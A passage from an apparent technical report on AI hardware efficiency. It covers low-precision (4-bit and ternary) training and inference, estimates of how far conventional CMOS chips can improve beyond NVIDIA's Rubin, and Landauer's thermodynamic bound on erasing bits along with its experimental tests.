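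That optimum depends on the rounding method and the hardware. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to simple integer rounding, applied only in the forward pass. They also assumed that the compute needed falls in proportion to the number of bits, but Rubin's peak rate rises 8.75-fold from 16 to 4 bits instead of fourfold, which would push the optimum lower.

Better rounding has since made 4-bit training practical. NVIDIA's recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four measures, and removing any of them made a 12-billion-parameter model train worse:

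- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay at higher precision.
- A random Hadamard transform mixes groups of 16 numbers before rounding, which spreads one extreme value over the whole group. The same transform on the other matrix cancels it out in the product. NVIDIA uses it only when calculating the gradients of the weights.
- Weights share scales in square blocks of 16 by 16, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
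- Gradients go through stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two nearest values at random, with the closer one more likely. In the example above, 0.18 would become 0.5 about 36% of the time and 0 otherwise, which is right on average. Ordinary rounding would erase it every time.

Later work refined this recipe and applied it to larger models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) added Four Over Six scaling and a less noisy way to keep gradients correct on average. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's largest 4-bit training run so far. The table shows how much higher the loss was with 4-bit training than with higher precision.

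| Work | Parameters | Tokens | Comparison | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit run | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Same | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | About 1.5% with NVFP4, 2.5% with MXFP4 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 1.2% |
| Same | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 0.81% |
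| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Short 16-bit continuations | Under 0.4% on average |

These gaps barely show on most benchmarks. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for its 8-bit counterpart. It did slightly better in mathematics. In coding it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspects may be noise.

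Nemotron 3 Ultra has the most impressive result but the weakest comparison with 16-bit training. NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens at 16 bits, rather than training a second model at 16 bits from the start. This measures how much loss a model quickly recovers after switching to 16 bits, but would miss any lasting damage from trillions of tokens at 4 bits. The run also became unstable at one point, but low precision was probably not the cause, because a copy switched to 16 bits became unstable in the same way.

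Short experiments can be misleading. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) reported nearly equal results at 4 and 16 bits for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but after only 100 billion tokens of training.

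Whether the gap keeps growing in very long runs is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) predicts that the most efficient precision rises with the amount of data. According to *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), low precision need not, in theory, impose a minimum error, and where the rounding happens affects how fast the error falls. The gap in the Nemotron 3 Ultra measurements has not grown so far. It was 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25% over the first 5 billion tokens of each continuation.

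### What stays at higher precision

None of these models trains entirely in 4 bits. The optimiser, the program that updates the weights, keeps a 32-bit master copy of them because one update usually changes a weight by far less than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. With only a 4-bit copy, most updates would round to zero.

The NVFP4 pretraining recipe also keeps accumulated gradients at 32 bits, and embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), normalisation steps and central attention calculations at 16 or 32 bits. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the final 15% of the network, the attention projections and several other groups of layers stay at higher precision.

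Researchers disagree about whether every model needs to exempt those layers. When Agrusa and colleagues ran every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training a small model on 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting its first or last layers. The model's unusual design normalises its internal vectors, which may have helped by limiting extreme values.

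Dory's developers gained only about 20% in overall training speed over BF16, far less than the four- to sixfold advantage NVIDIA advertises for 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips. The gain was smaller because 4-bit arithmetic speeds up only the main matrix multiplications, and converting numbers takes extra time. Larger models should gain more because their matrices are bigger.

### Correcting an efficiency figure for precision

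In a specification, a 4-bit FLOP and a 16-bit FLOP each count as one operation. To compare them fairly, forecasters have to account for the work that stays at higher precision and for any loss of quality.

The work that stays at higher precision matters more than its share suggests, because it runs so much more slowly. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the average rate on Rubin is

1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 35 + 0.15 ÷ 4) = 16.2 petaFLOP/s

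where 35 and 4 are the chip's peak rates at 4 and 16 bits. The 15% takes more time than the other 85%.

| Arithmetic on Rubin | Average peak rate (petaFLOP/s) | Peak efficiency at 2,300 watts (10¹² FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 16 bits | 4 | 1.7 |
| All at 8 bits | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| 85% at 4 bits, 15% at 16 bits | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| 85% at 4 bits, 15% at 8 bits | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| All at 4 bits | 35 | 15.2 |

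On Rubin, then, a 4-bit run that keeps 15% of its arithmetic at 16 bits has no advantage over an all-8-bit run. Real 8-bit runs also keep a few layers at 16 bits, which would make the two roughly equal. To gain much from 4 bits, a developer would have to move the precision-sensitive layers to 8 bits. NVIDIA lists that as an option, but its 8- and 12-billion-parameter experiments kept those layers at 16 bits.

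*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct way to correct for the quality lost at low precision. Its method does all the matrix multiplications of the linear layers in MXFP4. The paper fits a formula that predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and tokens, with a separate discount on each for low precision. A 4-bit run performed like an 8-bit run with 0.64 times the parameters and 0.94 times the tokens. Since training computation is proportional to parameters × tokens, each 4-bit operation was worth 0.64 × 0.94, or about 0.60, of an 8-bit one.

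Castro and colleagues still argue that 4-bit training can be the best choice, because the extra speed allows a larger model or more data. On a consumer GPU, they measured training speedups for a model's layers of up to about 1.8 times over 8-bit arithmetic and 2.6 times over 16-bit. If a 4-bit operation is worth 0.60 of an 8-bit one, a 1.8-fold speedup leaves a gain of about 8%. But the 0.60 figure comes from models with only 30 million parameters, and current recipes for larger models lose less.

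NVIDIA's comparison of the two 4-bit formats allows a rough estimate of how many extra tokens larger models need to make up for lower precision. With MXFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model ended about one percentage point further from the 16-bit loss than with NVFP4, and needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 result. If each percentage point multiplies the tokens needed by the same factor, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more tokens, and closing a gap of 1.5% would take about 59% more. Each 4-bit operation would then contribute between 0.63 and 0.88 times as much to training as a full-precision one.

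Applying both corrections to Rubin, with the sensitive layers at 8 bits, reduces its 15.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule to between 8.3 × 10¹² and 11.7 × 10¹². The corrected figure is 1.1 to 1.5 times the 8-bit figure, rather than the 2 times implied by the specification, and 4.8 to 6.7 times the 16-bit figure, rather than 8.75 times.

This correction could be too small or too large. It may be too small because each percentage point of loss probably takes proportionally more data to make up in a very long run, when the loss is falling more slowly. It may be too large because benchmark scores suggest that these loss gaps matter little in practice, and NVIDIA found that switching to 16 bits for the last part of training closes much of the gap.

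### Running finished models, and ternary weights

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, so it tolerates lower precision better than training does. Patel and Singh report that one method, GPTQ, can compress a trained model's weights to 3 or 4 bits each with little loss of accuracy. Activations are harder to compress because, in models above about 6.7 billion parameters, some are around a hundred times larger than typical values. A shared scale that accommodates these large activations rounds the rest towards zero.

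Storing only the weights in fewer bits reduces memory reads but leaves the multiplications at higher precision. This helps most when a chip generates text for a few users at a time, because nearly all the energy then goes into reading weights. Going from 16 to 4.5 bits per weight cuts the weight data read by a factor of 3.6.

Kumar and colleagues found that compressing a model to lower precision after training does more harm when the model has been trained on more tokens, probably because its weights hold more information. Beyond some point, further training made the compressed model worse. Models trained at low precision were harmed less by compression, so developers who plan to run a model at 4 bits have a reason to train it at low precision too.

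Ternary models go further and restrict each weight to −1, 0 or +1, so each weight carries about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). Multiplying by a ternary weight only requires adding, subtracting or skipping a number, so suitable hardware could do without multipliers for the weights.

The best-known ternary model is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) calls it the only public ternary model of significant scale at the time of that research. Newer ternary models include Maple, which *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists as a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active. These models are still far smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra.

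Ternary weights also do little to make training more efficient. Kumar and colleagues explain that a method that rounds only the weights still multiplies at high precision during training. Training adapts the weights to low precision, and the saving comes later, when the model runs. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with both weights and activations at 1 bit, but only for models of up to 800 million parameters. In those experiments, for a given model size in bytes, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and better than any higher precision tested.

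### Why the gains from shorter numbers must run out

Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings. Two more would reach 1 bit, the shortest a separately stored number can be. Transistors might keep improving for decades, but formats can't be shortened beyond that point.

The remaining halvings also save less than the earlier ones. If each block of 16 elements keeps its 8-bit scale, 4-bit numbers take up 4.5 bits each, 2-bit numbers 2.5 and 1-bit numbers 1.5, so going from 4 bits to 1 cuts storage only threefold. Shrinking the multipliers further saves little, because the accumulators already take up more space than they do. Quality also falls faster as formats get shorter, so a model would need more parameters or data to make up for it.

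Developers can still gain from the halvings in precision that hardware already offers. Those training at 16 bits could save a great deal by moving to 8 or 4. Those already at 8 bits could perhaps get the 1.1- to 1.5-fold gain estimated above for Rubin. There are three main proposals for further gains from low precision.

Better number formats can make 4-bit arithmetic more accurate and might make 2 or 3 bits usable, but the added accuracy can take more energy. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) describes a more accurate 4-bit format whose arithmetic unit does 25% fewer operations per joule than a plain NVFP4 unit. The penalty would be much smaller in a GPU that already handles several formats. Another approach replaces multiplication with shifts and additions. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that each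 operation on a weight then uses 42% to 46% as much energy as it would with multiplication. The saving for a whole system is smaller, especially when memory uses most of the energy.

**Lookup tables.** Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight 8-bit values shared by a block of 512 weights. Ibarra and colleagues put the storage at 3.125 bits per weight, including the table. The eight values can be chosen to match where a block's weights cluster, but all 512 weights share one table, whereas NVFP4 adjusts its scale every 16 weights. Storing the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 this way would take 1,094 gigabytes, 26% less than the roughly 1,490 needed in MXFP4. The multiplication still runs at 8 bits, at half the chip's 4-bit rate, so this feature saves memory energy but does not raise peak FLOP per joule.

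Sparsity that skips two of every four numbers can at most double the rate of arithmetic, and NVIDIA's figures for Rubin imply a gain of only 1.4 times. Sparser patterns could skip more, but each skipped number removes information, much as rounding does.

All three could still be worthwhile, and some of their savings could combine. A chip that used ternary weights and skipped half its activations might do several times as much useful work per joule as a 4-bit chip, if such models matched today's best. No one has shown this at the scale of a frontier model. Even if it works, each change raises efficiency only once, so the two halvings from 16 to 4 bits are a poor guide to future gains from shorter numbers.

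## How far conventional chips can still improve

Developers have few bits left to remove from each number, so most further gains will have to come from transistors, wires and chip design. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that such improvements could make 4-bit arithmetic on conventional chips about 300 times as efficient as it is on Rubin. That depends on much lower voltages and much shorter wires than chipmakers have planned. Putting the industry's forecasts into their formula gives a gain of only 3 to 15 times.

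### The energy used by one operation

Ho and colleagues add up two costs, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. Each switch has to charge at least one wire, so N has the same range in both terms. The formula describes 4-bit arithmetic at about room temperature.

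The paper counts a chip as conventional only if it is digital, stores information as electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and loses nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. This excludes analogue and optical chips, computing inside memory, and adiabatic circuits, which recover part of the switching energy.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch (attojoules) | 0.03 | 1 | 0.17 |
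| N, switches and wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| C, wire capacitance (attofarads per nanometre) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| L, average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| V, supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 |

The midpoints are geometric, so the highest value is as many times above the midpoint as the lowest is below it.

The range for Q comes from the energy needed to hold a bit reliably. Thermal energy is typically about kT (Boltzmann's constant times temperature), or about 0.004 attojoules (aJ) at 300 kelvin. A transistor needs an energy barrier well above this, or heat alone will flip it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the barrier must be 10 to 100 times kT. Earlier estimates ranged from about 0.03 to 0.6 aJ, and Ho and colleagues raised the upper end to 1 aJ.

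The estimate of N starts from a bare 4-bit multiplier, which has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, for a total of 368 transistors. The estimate uses 300 because designing the circuit as a whole can save some of these. In a typical chip, about a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives the lower bound of 30. The upper bound of 3,000 assumes that control logic and other overheads raise the transistor count tenfold and that few transistors are idle.

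A tenfold overhead seems realistic based on the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, ten times the 4,800 in a simple 16-bit multiplier.

Wire capacitance is 0.2 attofarads per nanometre and has barely changed since 2007. Better insulation between wires could cut it by a factor of about 4 at most. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also reduce it, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and wider spacing makes the chip less dense. Ho and colleagues still allowed for a tenfold cut in capacitance as an optimistic bound.

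They also inferred wire length from the H100. From its power, they calculated about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, which is five times the 48-nanometre gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's gate to the next) of a leading manufacturing process. They assumed this ratio would hold as transistors shrink. Their upper bound of 190 nanometres is five times the 38-nanometre pitch forecast for 2037 in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering association IEEE. Their lower bound is five times 2.5 nanometres, their estimate of the pitch for a transistor whose gate is as short as one repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

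In theory, a transistor can switch at a supply of only 36 millivolts. But it would then carry just four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving. Ho and colleagues therefore set the minimum at 0.1 volts, below the 0.2 volts at which Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues found energy use to be lowest. The maximum of 0.6 volts is another IRDS forecast.

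Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the formula. They cite a measurement for modern fin-shaped transistors that would amount to only 0.01 watts across a chip with 80 billion of them. They also left out the brief short circuit as a gate switches, which adds at most a factor of 1.5.

### From the ranges to an estimate

With every quantity at its midpoint, the calculation is short:

1. Switching the transistors takes 0.173 aJ × 300, or 52 aJ.
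2. One wire has a capacitance of 0.063 × 49, or about 3.1 attofarads. Multiplying by V² (0.06) gives 0.185 aJ.
3. Charging 300 wires takes 55 aJ.
4. The total is 107 aJ per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

The published figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁵, about half as much. Ho and colleagues got it from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. They drew each input so that intervals spanning the same ratio were equally likely. N, for example, was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. Capacitance, length and voltage might depend on one another in unknown ways, so the simulation also correlated them with random strength and direction, which widened the spread of results.

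The simulated average is lower because high and low draws do not cancel out. An energy component drawn at ten times its midpoint adds far more energy than one drawn at a tenth of its midpoint saves. In most draws, one of the two components is much larger than the other and determines the total.

The result, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, is a geometric mean with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 in either direction. The paper's table gives a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule for wires alone, but multiplying out the inputs for that range gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. This error does not seem to affect the central estimate, since a rough recalculation from the listed inputs gives about 5 × 10¹⁵.

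### Headroom above Rubin

To compare this limit with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Their summary of the paper gives the remaining possible improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold, roughly one standard deviation either side of the 207-fold estimate.

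The same method gives three different answers for Rubin, using NVIDIA's dense rates and a power of 2,300 watts:

| Number format | Rubin's peak (10¹² FLOP per joule) | Central limit (10¹² FLOP per joule) | Headroom | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7 | 290 | 169 times | 34 to 850 |
| 8-bit | 7.6 | 1,200 | 154 times | 31 to 770 |
| 4-bit | 15.2 | 4,700 | 309 times | 62 to 1,500 |

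If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these ranges cover about two-thirds of the probability, and a 90% range for 4-bit arithmetic would run from about 22 to 4,400 times. These probabilities reflect how unsure Ho and colleagues were about each input, so they are only as reliable as the input ranges. Running Rubin at its 1,800-watt setting would reduce each headroom figure by 6% to 22%.

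The answers differ because Rubin's energy per operation does not follow the square rule, under which halving the number of bits cuts the energy by a factor of 4. On Rubin, going from 16 to 8 bits cuts it by a factor of 4.4, close to the rule, but going from 8 to 4 bits cuts it only by a factor of 2. The model allows a factor of 4 for that second step, so Rubin has twice as much headroom at 4 bits as at 8 bits.

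Only the 4-bit result does not depend on the square rule, because the model describes a 4-bit circuit. The rule fits multipliers but not adders or wires, so the limits at 8 and 16 bits are probably too low, and the headroom too small. If energy doubled with each doubling of bits instead of quadrupling, the headroom would be 309 times at 8 bits and about 680 times at 16. The model's other main assumptions cause a larger error in the opposite direction, making the limits and the headroom too high.

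### Voltages, wires and memory

Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so it varies by a factor of 36 across the model's range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The lower end of that range is hard to justify, because De, Vangal and Krishnamurthy (2016) at Intel found that efficiency peaks when the supply voltage is close to the transistor's threshold voltage and gets worse below it. According to Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*, good performance below 0.3 volts will require new types of transistor. TSMC's newest process, N2, works best near the top of the model's range. The trade journalist Lammers reports that, according to TSMC, N2 transistors deliver substantially better performance per watt below 0.6 volts.

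A supply of about 0.25 volts is possible if speed hardly matters. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) modelled the transistors that IRDS forecasts for 2037. They found that ordinary logic would be about six times as efficient at 0.245 volts, the midpoint used above, as at the standard voltage. But they calculated this for chips drawing only 0.01 watts each, so matching one Rubin would take an enormous number of them.

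Ignoring leakage is also harder to justify at low voltage. At room temperature, a conventional transistor's current changes by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. With a 0.1-volt supply, an "on" transistor can therefore carry at most about 46 times the current of an "off" one. The tiny leakage that Ho and colleagues cite comes from transistors designed for much higher voltages, and a chip cannot combine it with such a low supply voltage.

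The wire lengths are optimistic too. A midpoint of 49 nanometres implies a gate pitch of about 10 nanometres, roughly a quarter of what the industry expects. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec keeps the pitch at 42 nanometres across several future generations, which would mean wires about 210 nanometres long. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) explains why the pitch stops shrinking. A gate shorter than about 12 nanometres loses control of the current, and the electrical contact beside it needs about 14 nanometres of width.

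The error in wire length is less certain for two reasons. First, manufacturers plan to stack transistors in layers, which could shorten wires without reducing the pitch. Second, the ratio of five is rough. Ho and colleagues attributed all of the H100's power to its wires, which overestimates their length, and assumed a supply of 1 volt instead of about 0.7, which roughly halves the estimated length.

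Even the highest value for the energy per switch, 1 aJ, is far below the 30 to 50 aJ that Mamaluy and colleagues calculate for a modern transistor. With its present gate capacitance, that transistor would have to run at 0.125 volts to reach 1 aJ. The lowest value, 0.03 aJ, is about 7 kT, below the roughly 100 kT (0.4 aJ) that they give as the practical minimum for reliable digital logic. They add that neural networks tolerate some errors and could operate below that minimum.

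The number of switches looks more realistic. The best 8-bit multiply-and-add circuit uses as much energy as 2,000 to 3,300 switches. Scaling that to 4 bits by the square rule, then dividing by two because the circuit performs two operations, gives 250 to 410 switches per operation. The midpoint of 300 therefore corresponds to a very good circuit with almost no control logic around it.

The limit is far too high for many workloads because it leaves out memory. At the central limit, a 4-bit operation takes 0.21 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Reading one byte from HBM4 takes about 54 picojoules on the highest estimate from Olgun and colleagues, as much energy as about 250,000 of those operations. Rubin performs only about 1,800 operations per byte when its 4-bit circuits and its memory both run at full speed. If its memory ran at full speed and never became more efficient, eliminating all the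 chip's other energy use would raise its efficiency only 2.2-fold. Training would gain more because it reuses each number more often.

### The same formula with the industry's forecasts

Most of these errors exaggerate the headroom, so the second and third rows below show the formula's results without them. Both rows use 300 switches per operation, today's wire capacitance, and the 190-nanometre wires and 0.6-volt supply that follow from the IRDS forecasts. The second row keeps the model's highest energy per switch. The third uses a modern transistor's gate capacitance, 64 attofarads, which gives 23 attojoules per switch at 0.6 volts.

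| Inputs | Energy per 4-bit operation (fJ) | Headroom above Rubin at 4 / 8 / 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 0.21 | 309 / 154 / 169 times |
| Forecast wires and voltage, 1 aJ per switch | 4.4 | 15 / 7.5 / 8.2 times |
| Forecast wires and voltage, modern transistor gate | 11 | 6.0 / 3.0 / 3.3 times |

The forecast improvements in wires and voltage account for only a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold gain in the last row. The other factor of 4 would come from eliminating the energy spent on memory, control logic and data movement. With today's wires of 240 nanometres and a supply of 0.7 volts, the formula gives about 16 fJ per 4-bit operation, while Rubin uses 66 fJ because it has to power those other functions too. No designer can eliminate all of that energy use, so even a sixfold gain may be too high an estimate for a whole chip built from such transistors.

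The main uncertainty in these lower estimates is the number of switches. If designers could do a 4-bit operation with 30 switches instead of 300, the headroom in the last two rows would be ten times as large. New transistors could also beat the forecasts. But the 150- to 300-fold gains require both voltage and transistor size to fall far below anything in the industry's plans, so they are better treated as an optimistic limit than a forecast.

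### What the industry roadmap implies

Chipmakers have traditionally aimed to cut the energy per switch by more than 30% with each manufacturing generation, every two to three years. The 2020 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) forecast an average cut of only about 11% per generation across the six generations from 2020 to 2034. Over the five steps between those generations, switching would become 1.8 times as efficient, compared with six times at the traditional rate. The IRDS attributed the smaller cuts to slow progress in reducing voltage and capacitance, particularly the unwanted capacitance between a transistor's gate and its contacts. The only remaining solution it identified for the years after 2025 was transistors that switch off more sharply than CMOS allows, most of which are too slow at normal voltages.

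Frank and Edwards found a similar gain in the 2022 edition, about twofold by 2037 with power held constant. The roadmap's chips could do up to 14.6 times as much computation per unit of area by then, but only by using about 8 times as much power in that area. Frank and Edwards estimated that efficiency could improve by a further factor of about 4 before thermal noise causes errors in the transistors, for a total gain of about eightfold.

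Much of the gap between 8-fold and 200-fold comes from what each group counts as the energy of a switch. Frank and Edwards start from the electrons in a single transistor channel, then multiply by 30 to 40 to account for the wires, unwanted capacitance and other gates that a real logic circuit has to drive. They estimate that a logic signal will take about 200 aJ around 2030. The midpoint values used by Ho and colleagues give 0.36 aJ for a switch and its wire together. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because a logic signal drives several transistors, but that cannot explain a difference of more than 500-fold.

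The eightfold figure leaves out better chip design, so whole chips could improve by more. Frank and Edwards compared ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the leader in 2022. Frontier performed about 41,600 times as many operations per joule, and they attributed a factor of about 200 to better transistors and a factor of 208 to better system design. Future design gains would multiply the eightfold gain, although AI accelerators already include some of the largest design improvements, such as specialised matrix circuits.

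IRDS has issued a new version every year since 2020, most recently a 2025 update, but its later forecasts do not predict a return to the earlier pace of improvement. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi plotted the 2024 edition's predictions alongside published results going back to 1980. They concluded that physical limits and unwanted capacitance and resistance have slowed improvements in switching energy and speed.

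TSMC is more optimistic than IRDS about its next processes. The power savings it promises for N2 and A16 would together raise computation per watt 1.6- to 1.8-fold over the 3-nanometre generation, which AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists as Rubin's process. Those two steps would deliver most of the roadmap's twofold gain, so either IRDS has been too pessimistic or progress will slow sharply after A16.

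### The floor of 100 femtojoules

In a 2026 review, Katti and colleagues put the minimum for CMOS much higher, at around 100 fJ per operation, but do not state the numerical precision. They cite Ho and colleagues as one of two sources, but that paper's central estimates are 0.21 fJ at 4 bits and 3.4 fJ at 16 bits.

Rubin is already below this floor. Dividing 2,300 watts by 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second gives 66 fJ per 4-bit operation. The figure is still only 90 fJ if a rack's full 227 kilowatts are divided among its 72 GPUs. Katti and colleagues' table includes another digital CMOS chip below the floor, Intel's Loihi 2, listed at 15 trillion operations per joule, or about 67 fJ per operation.

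The conflict mostly disappears if the floor refers to longer numbers, because Rubin uses 131 fJ per operation at 8 bits and 575 fJ at 16 bits, both above the 100 fJ floor. The floor also matches the 100 fJ that Mamaluy and colleagues give for the most efficient 8-bit multiplication and addition together, counting only the logic. Rubin uses 263 fJ for the pair, so by this measure it could become 2.6 times as efficient at 8 bits, close to the threefold possible improvement calculated above for today's transistor gates.

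That figure describes a good circuit built with present technology, and a process that used less energy per switch would lower it. By the square rule, the same circuit at 4 bits would need about 25 fJ for the pair, or 12.5 fJ per operation. A real workload on Rubin can still use more than the supposed floor of 100 fJ per operation, for example if the chip draws its full power but reaches less than two-thirds of its peak 4-bit rate.

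## What thermodynamics permits

The limits estimated for conventional chips come from their transistors and wires. Thermodynamics sets a much looser limit that applies to every computer. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If an 8-bit operation erased only ten bits, this limit would allow a chip more than four million times as efficient as Rubin. Real circuits erase far more bits per operation and use more energy per bit, which can lower the figure to a few hundred times Rubin's efficiency. A computer that erased almost no bits could in principle exceed both figures.

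### The heat released by erasing one bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the bound in 1961. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics in four steps:

1. Suppose a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2.
2. Erasure sets the memory to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is now possible, so its entropy is k ln 1, or zero.
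3. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin the bound, kT ln 2, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Some papers omit the factor of ln 2 and give the bound as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

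A computer also erases information when it discards the inputs of a calculation. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, two bits of information go in and 0.81 come out. A gate that keeps only its output must release at least 1.19 times kT ln 2 of heat.

Cooling the computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin the bound is a hundred times smaller than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. The minimum heat released into the room is therefore still kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the room's temperature.

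### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the bound directly for about fifty years. The first team to do so published its results in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account. The team stored one bit using a silica bead, two micrometres wide, in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points created two energy wells, and the bead represented 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the cell holding the water so that the water dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again.

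The drag lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT. The main weakness was that the bead ended in the wrong well at least 5% of the time. The minimum heat is lower when erasure sometimes fails, only about 0.19 kT at 80% success, so Bérut and colleagues averaged the heat over only the successful runs.

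Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They used a camera to track a particle 200 nanometres wide and applied a new voltage every 10 milliseconds, so that it moved as if it were in a double well with a barrier of 13 kT. Erasure took tens of seconds, and the extrapolated work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. As a control, they repeated the barrier changes without pushing the particle to one side. Nothing was erased because the particle could end in either well, and the extrapolated work fell to 0.05 kT. This is strong evidence that the 0.71 kT was due to the erasure.

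The bound applies to the average work. In some individual runs, random thermal motion carried the particle the right way, and the work was below kT ln 2 or even negative.

Researchers have found similar results with other memories. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) reports that erasing tiny magnets, which are closer to practical storage, released heat consistent with the bound to within two standard deviations. *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) describes a crystal of molecular magnets that reached the limit while operating fast. According to a review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), erasure in a trap with two unequal wells can take less than kT ln 2. This doesn't break the second law, because a particle that ends in the roomier well gains entropy there, which offsets part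 of the entropy lost in erasure.

These experiments confirm the physics but are not efficient computers. The researchers calculated the work done on the particle and left out the energy used by the equipment. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle emitted 0.075 joules in 15 seconds, about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ times the bound.

### Why speed and reliability cost more

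For slow erasures, the average heat follows a simple formula:

heat = kT ln 2 + B ÷ duration

B depends on the memory and on how the experimenter moves it. For the bead, B was about 8 kT-seconds, so a 10-second erasure released about 1.5 kT, twice the bound. A memory that settles faster can be erased faster for the same heat. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2021), Dago, Pereda and colleagues used a tiny vibrating beam that settled in 2.5 milliseconds. Slow erasures matched the bound to within about 1%, and erasures that took about 100 milliseconds in total exceeded it by 10%.

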